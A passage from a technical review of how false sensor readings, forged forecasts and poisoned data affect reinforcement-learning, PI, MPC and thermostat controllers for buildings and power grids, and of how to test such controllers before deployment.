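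Random noise sometimes did harm too. On the 6-node grid, it lowered the PPO policy's reward from −0.13 to −3.11, about half the drop caused by the deliberate attack. This is probably because a slightly wrong action can trigger penalties for overloaded lines and voltage violations, and a very large penalty if the simulator finds no workable power flow. The battery in CityLearn faces no comparable penalties, and a slightly wrong charge only uses a little more electricity.

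In another test on the same grid, the attacker tried to overload a particular line. The false readings made the policy charge a storage unit at peak demand, and the line exceeded its limit for more than 8 of the 24 hours.

The L2RPN policy's average reward fell from 202 to 42 under attack, even though it chose from a discrete list of actions, and it kept the grid running for about 5 steps instead of 18. Chen and colleagues found that the policy's scores for its best actions were very close, so slightly falsified readings easily changed which action ranked first. Close scores matter less for the battery because its neighbouring actions have similar effects. Switching the wrong power line can be much worse than charging a battery by 10% too much.

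*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a better result for adversarial training than the battery study did. A policy developed for the L2RPN competition trained normally for 100 rounds and then against a learned adversary for another 100. It became more robust and performed better even without an attack.

In the 2021 paper's example, however, the adversary disconnected power lines rather than falsifying readings. When it cut an important line under the ordinary policy, the failure spread to several others within six steps, and a blackout soon followed. The adversarially trained policy kept the grid running. A policy trained with broken lines learns to handle difficulties that it may also meet in normal operation, whereas one trained with false readings learns to rely less on its inputs, which is a disadvantage whenever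 they are correct. This difference may explain why the training helped normal performance in one study and harmed it in the other.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act earlier, by altering the data a controller learns from. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, tested this on a detailed simulation of a Stockholm apartment heated through its ventilation. The controller was a PID loop rather than a neural network, but it was tuned automatically on recorded airflow and temperature data. Small changes to those records made its temperature control substantially worse. Controllers tuned on about 150 hours of data were more vulnerable than those tuned on 15 hours or less, so collecting more data is no defence if the attacker can alter all of it. Gunn et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement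 Learning-Driven Energy Pricing*, attacked a learned policy that sets electricity prices for small local grids. Corrupting the data from a small fraction of these grids could slow the policy's learning considerably or, with larger changes, make it run at a loss. Their defence removes the training records that most influence what the policy learns. Poisoning matters most for controllers that keep learning after installation, like the one in Indiana.

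### How much of this applies to heating?

The battery results do not transfer directly to a heated house. The CityLearn experiments use recorded electricity demand, so the policy cannot make a room colder. A battery can also switch from full charge to full discharge every hour, while a heat pump can only heat more or less, and a house changes temperature slowly enough to dampen the effect of short errors.

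If a heating policy doesn't overreact to small changes in its inputs, a small error in the room temperature reading shifts the actual temperature by only about the same amount. An attacker who can change the reading by 0.3 °C can make a policy that aims for 21 °C warm the example house to about 21.3 °C at most, which takes about 1.4% more heat when it is 0 °C outside. By comparison, the restricted attack raised the SAC policy's electricity use by almost 10% with a limit of the same size on its changes. To do much more damage in the house, the attacker would need a network that overreacts to small changes, or would have to falsify prices and forecasts as well.

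*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Temperature Control in Buildings and Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 thesis from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, directly addresses attacks on learned temperature control. It starts from the premise that traditional building controls waste energy because they cannot account for the nonlinear way buildings heat up and cool down.

*Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (2023) describes a SAC policy that schedules flexible electricity, gas and heat loads together. The policy trains against an adversary that alters its observations, using the state-adversarial model explained earlier. Scheduling a whole energy system is quite different from controlling the temperature of one room.

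Khouja, Jendoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing MARL for Energy Control*, used the CityLearn simulator to train policies for six simulated houses over three months. Each policy controlled a cooling device, a hot-water store and a battery, and lost reward when the indoor temperature strayed from the desired one. The policies coped well when the researchers removed some of them or some of the equipment, but a policy could pass that test and still respond badly to a false temperature reading. This version of the simulator records discomfort, so researchers could use it to repeat the battery attacks on a cooling system and measure the effect on occupants.

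## Are thermostats and model-based controllers any safer?

A false temperature reading misleads any controller that relies on the sensor, whether it is a thermostat, a model predictive controller or a neural network. A fair test of the neural network therefore has to subtract the harm that the same false data would cause with a simpler controller.

### The error that every controller makes

Suppose a controller in the example house adds k kilowatts of heat for every degree that the reading falls. If an attacker adds b degrees to every reading, the controller delivers less heat, and the room cools until heat supply and heat loss balance again. The room temperature then changes by

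−b · k / (k + H)

where H is the heat loss, 0.2 kW per degree. A heat pump that goes from off to full power over 2 °C has a k of 4, so a reading 0.5 °C too high leaves the room 0.48 °C too cold. Doubling k makes it 0.49 °C. However steeply the controller responds, the final error in the room is never larger than the error in the sensor.

Proportional-integral (PI) control, which is PID control without the rate-of-change term, leaves the room off by the full 0.5 °C because it keeps adjusting until the reading matches the setpoint. MPC that aims for a fixed temperature produces about the same error. If a learned policy let the room cool by 2 °C under the same attack, about 1.5 °C of that would be due to the network.

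This reasoning assumes that the false reading still rises and falls with the true temperature. A reading that is stuck at one value can do much more damage.

### A reading stuck just above the setpoint

*On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (Cash, Morales and colleagues, 2022) simulates the cooling of a 29,750 m³ space on a July day in Orlando, Florida. PI loops ran the fans and the chilled-water pump to hold 22 °C. Without an attack, the system used 1,303.70 kWh between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The simulated attacks falsified the room temperature readings for the same 12 hours, either by adding a constant error such as 1 °C or by replacing every reading with 22.005 °C.

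Both attacks raised the energy use of the fans, the pump and the chiller. Cash and colleagues show the increases only in charts and call them significant without giving a figure, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The frozen reading is the more interesting attack, because 0.005 °C is far less than the error of an ordinary sensor. The PI loop sets the airflow as

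airflow = Kp · (reading − 22) + Ki · (reading − 22, added up over time)

Kp and Ki are constants that an engineer chooses. When the reading is frozen at 22.005 °C, the first term is negligible, but the second grows for as long as the attack lasts because the reading never falls in response to the extra cooling. The cooling therefore increases until the attack ends or the equipment reaches its limit. If the reading were instead always 1 °C too high, the loop would settle once the room was 1 °C cooler.

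The 2022 version of the study claims that such small errors hardly affect comfort. This is doubtful for a frozen reading, because nothing in the loop stops the room from getting colder. The error also grows as the room cools. At 20 °C, a reading of 22.005 °C is about 2 °C too high. A robustness test that keeps every reading within 0.5 °C of the true temperature would therefore exclude most of this attack, even though a stuck sensor can cause the same error by accident.

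A thermostat is no safer here. Suppose the example house has one that turns on the heat pump below 21.5 °C. If its reading sticks at 21.4 °C, the heat pump runs at full power indefinitely. With 0 °C outside, the house would slowly approach 40 °C unless somebody intervened.

Cash and colleagues simulated the energy use but tested the interception on real Siemens equipment, placing two small computers between the sensor and the controller. The interception changed the timing of messages, and a classifier detected this change with 100% accuracy from five minutes of data. This defence would work with any type of controller, but it would not detect false readings caused by a lamp next to the sensor.

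### PI control and MPC in the same building

*Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (Ge, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) compares PI control with MPC in a simulated five-room commercial building in winter. The attacker could shift the south room's temperature reading by up to 5 °C in either direction, and chose the shifts to make the heat pump work as hard as possible. The study reports results only for attacks on this sensor, the most damaging one the researchers found, although it also set out to cover attacks on actuators.

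| Measure | PI, normal | PI, attacked | MPC, normal | MPC, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat pump energy for three rooms over three months (kWh) | 3,099 | 3,089 | 3,297 | 4,067 |
| Mean squared temperature error, south room | 5.06 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.28 |
| Valve operations, centre room | 33 | 980 | 16 | 15 |
| Estimated heat pump life (years) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13.2 |

The energy row is the sum of the study's figures for the three rooms. Under attack, energy use rose by 23% with MPC and hardly changed with PI control. MPC also lost more accuracy, but even under attack it kept the south room closer to its setpoint than PI control did when not attacked. MPC had higher adversarial regret on both energy and temperature, but occupants who only cared about temperature would still prefer it.

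PI control did far worse on valve wear. In the centre room, whose sensor was not attacked, the valve operated almost 30 times as often. MPC avoided this because it could change the valves only once every five minutes. This limit doesn't depend on prediction, so an engineer could add it to a PI controller too.

The 23% is not a good estimate for MPC in general, because this MPC minimised only the distance from the setpoint and had no penalty for using more energy. The attacker's formula for heat pump energy uses the false temperature instead of the true one, so the attack may not be the worst possible for either controller. The study gives exactly 1,312.73 kWh for the west room both under PI control with the attack and under MPC without it. This may be a copying error, in which case the totals would change.

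### Moving people on paper

Some ventilation systems set the airflow based on the number of people in each room. In *BIoTA*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2021) searched for attacks on such a system with a solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a list of conditions or proves that none exist. The controller follows fixed equations for heat and CO2 and has no neural network.

It also checks that the reported number of people matches a secure count at the building's entrances, that no room exceeds its capacity, and that the CO2 and temperature readings are consistent with the reported occupancy. An attacker therefore has to misreport which rooms people are in without changing the total, and alter the other readings to match.

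In one example, the attack reported 17 people at the entrance who were really in another zone. Energy use rose from 79.69 to 82.23 kWh, or 3.2%, although the study describes the attacker's goal as 5%. The effect was larger in the zone where those people really were, which received air for one person instead of 18. Its temperature fell from about 24 to 17 °C, and its CO2 rose from 1,000 to 1,282 parts per million. In a home, reporting two people in the kitchen and bathroom when they were really in the living room raised energy use from 16.41 to 18.37 kWh, or 12%.

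An engineer could have predicted this controller's weakest point from its ventilation rates. It supplies about 31 cubic feet of air per minute for each person in the zone that lost people, 37 at the entrance and 42 in a laboratory, so an attacker would waste the most energy by falsely reporting people in the laboratory. Over a year of attacks, the highest extra cost the solver found was about $304 if the attacker could alter every zone, but less than $20 without access to the laboratory. The study's electricity prices are inconsistent, so the ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Altering a single zone achieved nothing, because the total no longer matched the count at the entrances.

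### How forged forecasts mislead MPC

Unlike a thermostat, MPC depends on forecasts. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) calculates how much a forged forecast can worsen the performance of a controller that has a perfect model and accurate measurements of its own equipment.

Their example is a battery that serves electricity demand. The controller tries to keep the battery half full without charging or discharging it too hard, and its cost adds up the squares of both quantities. Without limits on the battery, the best plan is a linear function of the demand forecast, so doubling the forecast error doubles the error in the plan. The extra cost is

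ΔJ = dᵀ Ψ d

where d lists the forecast errors for all hours and Ψ is a matrix that depends only on the battery model and the cost weights. If δ limits the overall size of d (the square root of the sum of its squares), the worst forgery costs

ΔJ = λ₁ · δ²

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Ψ, and the matching eigenvector gives the pattern of errors to add. Neither the true forecast nor the battery's charge appears in this formula. An attacker who knows the model can therefore calculate the most harmful pattern once and use it every day, whereas the gradient of a neural network usually changes from one observation to the next.

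Because the cost grows with the square of the error, larger forgeries do disproportionately more harm. With demand data from a US utility, forgeries of size 2, 7 and 20 raised the cost by 85%, 1,000% and 8,500%. This cost is an abstract measure, not an electricity bill. The calculation fixes the plan for all 120 hours at the start, so errors in the battery's charge accumulate. Ordinary MPC would replan every hour from the true charge, so its cost would probably rise much less.

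The attacker can also target the battery's peak power instead of cost. Forgeries that Li and colleagues designed for this purpose raised peak power by up to 53%. Cost rose much less than under the attack on cost, so an operator who monitored only costs might miss the forgery.

### When no plan satisfies the limits

A forged forecast can also leave MPC without any plan that meets its constraints. Li and colleagues mention this possibility but do not measure how often it happens.

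Suppose MPC has to keep the example house above 20 °C for the next 24 hours. The room is at 21 °C and it is 0 °C outside, but a forged forecast gives −25 °C for the whole day. At full power the heat pump can keep the house at most 40 °C warmer than outdoors, so the model predicts that the room will fall below 20 °C after about nine hours. Because no permitted plan prevents this, the optimiser returns no solution.

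A false room temperature can cause the same problem with a much smaller error. If the sensor reads 19.8 °C and the lower limit is 20 °C, the pump can't close the gap within the first 15 minutes. The controller then uses whatever fallback its programmer chose. Repeating the previous command is probably harmless for an hour, but not for a day if that command was "off".

Designers usually avoid this by letting the plan break a comfort limit for a large penalty. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) allows such violations even in the version it calls hard-constrained, because the simulated house could start outside the comfort range and had no cooling. With this change, the forged cold spell would make MPC overheat the example house slightly, wasting energy but not leaving anyone cold.

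Forecast errors can raise MPC's costs even without an attacker. In *Should we use model-free or model-based control?* (2024), MPC managing a residential battery cost 13.1% more with ordinary forecasts than with exact knowledge of future demand and prices. The learned controller did better than MPC with ordinary forecasts. Comparisons that give MPC perfect forecasts therefore overstate how well it would perform in practice.

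### Buildings that follow a grid signal

Some commercial buildings earn money by adjusting their power use to meet a target from the grid operator. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (Tian, Sun and Qiao, 2023) simulates such a building, in which a model predictive controller (MPC) sets the airflow every 30 seconds to meet the target.

The attacker falsified the temperature readings for the room and the cooled air entering it. The false values had to pass standard fault-detection rules, such as one requiring the incoming air to be cooler than the room. The attack raised the typical gap between actual and target power from 0.92 kW with true readings to 9.76 kW without triggering an alarm, while the room stayed close to 24 °C.

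This MPC is vulnerable because it calculates its power use from the same two temperatures. If they are wrong, it chooses the wrong airflow for the target. Checking the calculated power against an electricity meter would probably expose much of the error, unless the attacker could alter the meter too.

Tian and colleagues defended against the attack with a resilient version of MPC. It assumes that each reading may be wrong by a certain amount, then chooses the airflow that gives the smallest expected error under the worst permitted attack. This reduced the gap to 2.64 kW, 73% less than under ordinary MPC. With a more detailed building model, the reduction was 71%. The remaining gap was almost three times the normal one. The calculation took about six seconds per step, fast enough for a controller that acts every 30 seconds.

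*Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a resilient MPC that temporarily ignores its sensors when a reading differs too much from the value it predicted earlier. It then follows a stored plan for a limited number of steps. The length of that plan is based on the assumption that large false readings occur at random with a known probability, so long runs of them are unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty data link but not for a determined attacker, who can falsify every reading until the stored plan runs out.

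An attacker who can write commands does not need to mislead the controller. In Sun (2024), *Building Intelligence with Layered Defense Using Security-Constrained Optimization and Security Risk Detection*, a report to the US Department of Energy, the simulated attacker intercepted the data of a building under PI control and used MPC to choose harmful commands for its equipment. Power use rose by up to 55% without triggering the fault-detection rules. A learned policy would have given the same protection as PI control, since the attacker bypassed the controller.

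### What is different about a network?

Liebeskind and colleagues ran PI control, MPC and learned policies on the same simulated house in Brussels, without attacks. The numbers in the table are for their versions of these controllers.

| Controller | Inputs | Response to a small false change | Limits | How to predict the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | One room temperature | Nothing, or a full switch | Those of the equipment | By hand |
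| PI control | Room temperature and setpoint | Small at first, but grows if the error persists | Those of the equipment | From two constants and a model of the room |
| MPC | Measured temperature and heat, comfort limits, 288 forecast values | Often gradual, but can jump | Explicit, but comfort limits apply to predictions | Run the optimiser again with the false input |
| Learned policy | 27 numbers, 10 of them weather data | Varies between observations | Usually a penalty during training | Test or analyse the network |

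MPC uses more inputs than the network does, so the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Its 288 forecast values are three quantities (outdoor temperature, sunlight and heat from occupants and appliances) at 96 time steps. In MPC, physics determines how each value affects the plan. In the example house, a forecast that is 1 °C too warm for one hour makes MPC underestimate heat loss by 0.2 kWh. If the forecast were 1 °C too warm all day and nothing corrected the error, the house would end up about 0.4 °C too cold. Training does not stop a network from giving that forecast ten times the correct weight, or the wrong sign.

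A controller that responds steeply to small changes in its input is not necessarily dangerous. No controller responds more steeply than a thermostat at its switching point, where a tiny change in the reading turns the heating fully on or off. But the thermostat soon reverses a wrong switch if the reading still follows the true temperature.

Explicit constraints protect MPC less than they seem to. As Liebeskind and colleagues point out, MPC keeps a real room within its limits only as far as the model and forecasts are accurate. A limit on the heat pump's power holds whatever the sensor reads, but a programmer can put the same limit on a neural network's output.

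The strongest argument for the older methods is that an engineer can often calculate the effect of a false reading before anyone installs the controller. But someone still has to do the calculation, and the valve that operated 980 times was run by a PI controller, which is one of these older methods.

### The missing comparison

No study described here compares a learned policy, MPC and a thermostat on the same building under attacks with the same perturbation budget, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere. Ge and colleagues did not test a learned policy, and the battery experiments in CityLearn did not include MPC.

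The closest comparison is Chen and colleagues' attacks on controllers of a 39-node power grid, which harmed MPC much less than the learned policies. This is some evidence that a neural network can add to the harm an attack does, but mistakes have worse consequences in a power grid than in a heated house, so the difference could be much smaller in a house.

Without a direct comparison, we can't say that learned heating controllers are generally more vulnerable than MPC. A thermostat is clearly safer in one respect, because false prices or weather forecasts can't affect it. But its owner gives up the savings that forecasts make possible.

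The Brussels house would be a good place to compare MPC with learned policies under false readings. When the researchers gave comfort the largest weight in their main comparison, MPC and the two types of learned policy differed by at most 2% in energy use. If the same false readings then made one of them perform much worse than the others, its normal performance could not explain the difference.

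## Which tests find the failures before deployment?

The tests differ mainly in how thoroughly they search for failures. Tests with unfamiliar weather and random errors show how a policy performs under ordinary disturbances, while attacks and automated searches are designed to find the specific inputs that make it fail. The weather and random-error tests are worth running first because they take little effort, but passing them is weak evidence of safety.

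### Unfamiliar weather and buildings

Building researchers often test a policy in weather that was not in its training data. In their 2024 comparison, Manjavacas and colleagues moved SAC policies for the five-zone office between three climates. In the cool climate, the average penalty was 14% larger for a policy trained in the hot climate than for one trained in the cool climate. For the reverse move, from cool to hot, the penalty was 6% larger. Training one policy on all three climates in turn did not help much, because training on each new climate partly erased what the policy had learned from the earlier ones.

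*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) lets testers vary the building as well. It contains 6,000 simulated buildings, from single-zone houses to offices with 15 zones. In one experiment on 100 houses, policies that were each trained on a single house performed consistently, while a policy trained on many other houses usually held the right temperature but failed badly in a few. An average over all the houses would largely hide those failures.

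Neither kind of test shows how a policy responds to false readings, because every input is still true. The same is true of the random weather that Manjavacas and colleagues used to train the Madrid controller. They varied the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and sunlight between simulated winters, but the simulation applied the same weather to the house that it gave the policy as input.

### Random errors and sensor faults

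A tester can also add random errors to the readings while leaving the building alone. This exposes software mistakes and gross oversensitivity, but random errors rarely push many inputs in the harmful direction at once. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with deliberate attacks on simulated robots that work from camera images. Averaged over several budgets, one controller succeeded in 87% of its tasks under random noise and 47% under the most damaging of five attacks.

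Rare failures are also easy to miss. If 0.03% of random trials fail, a test of 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of finding none.

Errors that last for hours are more realistic than errors that change independently at every step, and they do more harm in a house that stores heat. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard way to generate them, adds a small random change at each step and pulls the error slowly back towards its average. *Sinergym*, a simulator discussed below, uses this process for weather. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) describes how to match it to real weather records by subtracting a moving average and fitting the process to what remains. A tester could do the same with the recorded difference between a cheap room sensor and an accurate one.

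Specific faults need their own tests, in which the tester makes the room sensor in turn read 2 °C too high, read 2 °C too low, drift, stick at one value or stop reporting. These tests reveal lasting harm and bad fallback behaviour, and they require no access to the network. They miss combinations of small errors that an attacker could choose across several inputs. No study described here has tested a learned heating policy against such a set of faults.

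### What should the attacker be allowed to change?

Before running an attack, the tester has to set a budget ε, which limits how much each input can be changed. Because ε is a fraction of each input's range, the same ε allows very different physical errors from one input to another.

| Input | Range | Change at ε = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room temperature | 15 to 25 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Outdoor temperature | −10 to 30 °C | 1.2 °C |
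| Electricity price | 0 to 40 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Hour of the day | 0 to 23 | 41 minutes |

An attack budget ε defined as a fraction of each input's range works only if the range is realistic. In the 2024 study by Manjavacas and colleagues, most inputs have a declared range of −5 million to 5 million because those are the limits of the simulator's output. A budget of 0.03 applied to that range would permit a temperature error of 300,000 °C. It is safer to set a limit in degrees or cents, based on the sensor and the attacker, and then convert it to ε.

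Tests should keep fixed any input that the assumed fault or attack could not change. An attacker who falsifies the forecast usually can't change the hour, because the controller has its own clock, or alter the controller's record of its last command. Prices can stay fixed in a test of a faulty thermostat, but they have to change in a test of a compromised price feed. Testers should state what access they assume for each test, since an attack on all inputs at once may be beyond any real attacker.

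False readings also have to change plausibly from one step to the next. The room temperature in the example house changes by only about 0.1 °C in 15 minutes, even with the heat pump fully on or off. An attack that adds 0.3 °C at one step and subtracts 0.3 °C at the next makes the reading jump by about 0.6 °C, which a simple check would catch. The tester can avoid such jumps by limiting how fast the error changes. With a limit of 0.05 °C per step, the attack needs an hour and a half to build up an error of 0.3 °C.

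Forecasts need a similar rule, because a believable forged forecast would give the same hour nearly the same error in each observation. In the controller that Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues trained, the outdoor temperature for 3 p.m. appears in the observations from 9 a.m. until 3 p.m., so an attack that treats every observation separately could give that temperature seven unrelated errors.

A tester can keep an attack plausible by describing all of it with a few numbers, such as its start, length and size. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that attacks on a simulator's physics are often more plausible when a few parameters define them. But the tester should also run the attack without these limits. If the unrestricted version does much more damage, the policy's safety depends on somebody checking the data.

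### Gradient attacks and copied policies

Gradient attacks are the quickest way to find out whether small, coordinated changes to a policy's inputs can alter its action. The tester owns the network and can use its parameters, so these attacks are stronger than most real attackers could manage.

Testing with only a single-step attack can miss failures. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested learned policies in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. In the landing task, a SAC policy kept 97% of its normal score under a single-step attack, averaged over budgets up to 0.05, but 59% under a ten-step attack. A DQN policy in the same task did slightly better under the ten-step attack, keeping 85% of its score compared with 79% under the single-step one. Testers should therefore run both attacks and report the lower score.

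The harm also depends on when the attacks occur. One of the robot controllers in *ARB4WM* averaged 58% of the maximum score when the attacks altered every image, and 96% when they altered only every sixth. Attacks on the first half of a run did more harm than attacks on the second half, because these controllers have a memory that early false images can corrupt. In a house, stored heat also prolongs the effects of earlier errors, so a test that falsifies only scattered readings would probably miss the worst cases.

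Ordinary gradient attacks also don't plan ahead, so they may miss a way to cause six cold hours in a row.

Testers can compute attacks on a copy of the policy to see what an attacker without access to the original network could do, but the result depends heavily on the copy. When Zhang and colleagues transferred attacks between four robot controllers, attacks computed on one controller cut the others' scores by about 76%, while attacks computed on another cut them by about 55%. A tester who trains only one copy could therefore seriously underestimate the risk. Using several copies with different structures gives a better estimate.

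### Learned adversaries

A learned adversary can plan ahead, so it may learn to cool the house slightly all afternoon before an evening of high energy prices. Training one takes far more computation than a gradient attack, and a badly trained adversary can make a vulnerable policy look safe.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each of eight training methods on three simulated robots against 2,328 trained adversaries with different settings. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216.

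In these results, a policy's normal score is a poor guide to its performance under attack. On a walking robot, the policy with the highest normal score fell from 6,403 to 185 under the strongest type of attack, even though its training method was designed to make it robust. Another policy scored 4,800 normally and 4,444 in its worst case.

Test results also depended on the type of adversary. In one test on a running robot, a policy scored 4,681 against the best adversaries of one type and 3,728 against the best of another. A tester who used only the first type would have overestimated the policy's worst score by about a quarter.

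One full set of adversaries took about 1,382 processor-hours for each policy, or just under two days on a computer with 32 processor cores. That is reasonable for a manufacturer that plans to install the same policy in thousands of heat pumps, but excessive for a single house. A building simulator may run much more slowly than these robot simulators, so the same test could take longer.

In an example closer to building equipment, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested wind farm controllers against adversaries that falsified sensor readings, including adversaries developed alongside other controllers. In its worst case, the most robust controller still produced 8% more power than the baseline, while two others lost 32% and 39% in theirs. Testing every controller against every adversary in this way is sensible for heating too, because an adversary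 trained against one controller may find a weakness in another that the second controller's own adversary missed.

### Searching for a broken rule

The attacks above are mostly designed to lower the reward, which mixes comfort with cost. Falsification searches directly for a case that breaks a stated requirement. It needs only a simulator of the complete system, so it applies equally to a thermostat, an MPC controller or a neural network.

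The method used here comes from *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018). It first turns the requirement into a score that is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when the system violates it. For example, "the room is above 18 °C" becomes T − 18, where T is the room temperature in °C. When a requirement has two conditions, its score is the smaller of their scores if both must hold and the larger if either is enough.

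Take the rule "never below 18 °C while occupied". At any moment, the house obeys it if nobody is home or the room is warm enough. Let u be 10 when the house is empty and −10 when somebody is there. The score for a whole day is then

φ = lowest value during the day of max( u, T − 18 )

If the room drops to 17.2 °C at 3 p.m. with nobody home, the larger number is 10 and the rule still holds. If the lowest temperature while the family is home is 18.4 °C, the day scores 0.4. If it is 17.5 °C, the day scores −0.5.

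Temperatures of 18.4 °C and 20.9 °C would both pass a yes-or-no test, but their scores differ because 18.4 °C is much closer to failure. That difference can be used to guide the search toward failures.

Next, the tester uses a few numbers to describe what could go wrong. For the example house, these could be the outdoor temperature, the size of the room sensor error, the hour it starts, how long it lasts, and the errors in the weather and price forecasts. Each set of values for these six numbers defines one simulated day.

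Bayesian optimisation then looks for the day with the lowest score:

1. Simulate perhaps ten randomly chosen days and record their scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested day and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Choose the day with the lowest value of (predicted score − k · uncertainty), where k sets how much the search favours unexplored cases.
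4. Simulate that day, add its score to the data, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.8 for one day, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a score of 1.0 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.6. With k = 2, the values are 0.6 and −0.2, so the search tries the second day even though its predicted score is higher. The search stops when it finds a negative score or runs out of simulations.

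Ghosh and colleagues fit a separate model to each part of the rule and then combine the predictions, because the complete score has sharp corners where it switches from one condition to another. A Gaussian process that assumes a smooth curve fits those corners badly.

Falsification searches only the cases that the tester has described. If the six numbers cannot represent a stuck sensor, the search will never find the failures it causes. Adding a separate error for each of 31 inputs at each of 96 daily steps would cover more cases, but the search would then have to choose 2,976 numbers, far too many for this method. A learned adversary is better at finding attacks that change at every step. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the controller is safe. Such a proof requires the methods in the next section.

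### What guided search found in other machines

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) directly compares random and guided search. The researchers tested 20 learned controllers for simulated machines, including walking robots, a pendulum, a helicopter and an F-16 fighter jet. They tested no building controllers, and most of the machines can fall or crash within seconds.

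The researchers recorded a safe run, then shifted the machine's state slightly at points along it and let the controller continue. A shifted state counted as a failure if the machine later broke its safety rule. For each point, the guided search tried 10 random shifts and then 30 chosen by Bayesian optimisation. The random search tried 40,000 shifts for each controller. For the most complex robot, a humanoid, the guided search changed only the nine most important quantities.

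| Controlled machine | Failures, random search | Failures, guided search | Failures the shield prevented | Fewer failures in a new search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% | 100% | 100% |
| Hopping robot (PPO) | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid robot (PPO) | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |

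Guided search produced a higher failure rate than random search for all 20 controllers. The increase was about 290-fold for the pendulum but only 15% for one of the hopping robots. These failure rates don't measure the chance of failure in normal use, because guided search concentrates its trials where failures are more likely. But they show that a random test that finds no failures can be misleading. For the helicopter, random search found at most one failure in 40,000 trials.

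Xiong and colleagues then used the failures to train a shield. Its detector classifies the current state as safe or unsafe, and if the state is unsafe, a second policy takes over from the original one. They rewarded this second policy for reaching states that the detector classifies as safe and for staying far from a violation.

The last two columns of the table measure different things. The shield stopped 91.9% of the attacks on the original humanoid controller, but a new search against the controller and shield together found only 22.9% fewer unsafe states than before. A manufacturer that retested the shield only on the old failures would have greatly overestimated its protection. The shield performed better for the pendulum and the F-16, and it changed the average reward by only about 6%.

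The shield is not guaranteed to work, because a robot that is already falling may be beyond rescue and the detector has learned only from failures that earlier searches found. The experiments also changed the machine's true state, and the shield could observe the change. In a building, an attacker could instead falsify a room sensor, and a detector that uses the same sensor would also receive the false value.

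For the walking robots in the study, the researchers had no physical limits to work from, unlike the other machines, which came with limits on the starting state. They therefore increased ε until random shifts broke every controller of a given robot. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it is a poor way to choose a budget for a building because it guarantees that failures exist.

### What to measure

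A test should report the electricity used, its cost, the peak power and the number of compressor starts, both with and without the attack. The unattacked figures matter because a useless policy can look robust. For example, a policy that always runs a heat pump at half power would perform the same under attack because it ignores its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, a PPO policy that had learned the landing task poorly scored 28 to 47% higher under attack than without. Another PPO policy, on the motorway task, kept exactly 100% of its score under every attack, with or without a defence, probably because it took much the same actions whatever it observed.

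Test reports should measure comfort in more than one way. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sinergym* that the share of time outside the comfort range is unreliable, since a long, slight deviation is often better than a short, severe one. With a lower limit of 20 °C, ten hours at 19.9 °C add up to one degree-hour and one hour at 15 °C adds up to five, yet the first case looks ten times worse by share of time. Degree-hours fix this, but they can't distinguish one hour at 15 °C from 50 hours at 19.9 °C, so the report should also include the lowest temperature during occupied hours.

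Averages over many runs can hide the worst ones. Andam and colleagues summarise their runs with the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters. That helps when comparing training methods, but in a heating test it could discard every dangerous night. *RoAd-RL* offers conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst runs. With 100 simulated winters, a tester could report the average of the worst five alongside the single worst.

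The battery attacks in CityLearn showed that the share of changed actions is a bad measure of harm. In the example house, switching the pump off for six hours in a row does far more harm than switching it wrongly at every second step, even though it changes at most a quarter of the day's 96 actions instead of half.

Testers should run a thermostat through the same test with the same false readings, so that they can subtract the harm that does not come from the neural network. Taboga and colleagues already divide each policy's score by a conventional controller's score over the same period, but without attacks.

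Finally, the report should describe how hard the attacker tried, including the number of steps, restarts and adversaries. Weak attacks give false assurance because they can fail even when the controller is unsafe. A naive gradient attack may fail against a policy with discrete actions because it has no gradient to follow, and an input filter may block an attack that wasn't designed to get past it. In *ARB4WM*, image filters recovered part of the lost performance, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attack took the filters into account.

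### What the simulators can test

*Sinergym* connects learned policies to EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator. Its standard version has four buildings (two offices, a warehouse and a data centre) and 87 ready-made test cases, and users can add their own, as the Madrid team did. It is well suited to testing policies in unfamiliar weather because users can combine any building with different weather files and add random variation. Users can also insert a small program, called a wrapper, between the building and the policy. The standard wrappers perform tasks such as rescaling inputs, but a tester could write one that falsifies a reading while the simulated room keeps its true temperature.

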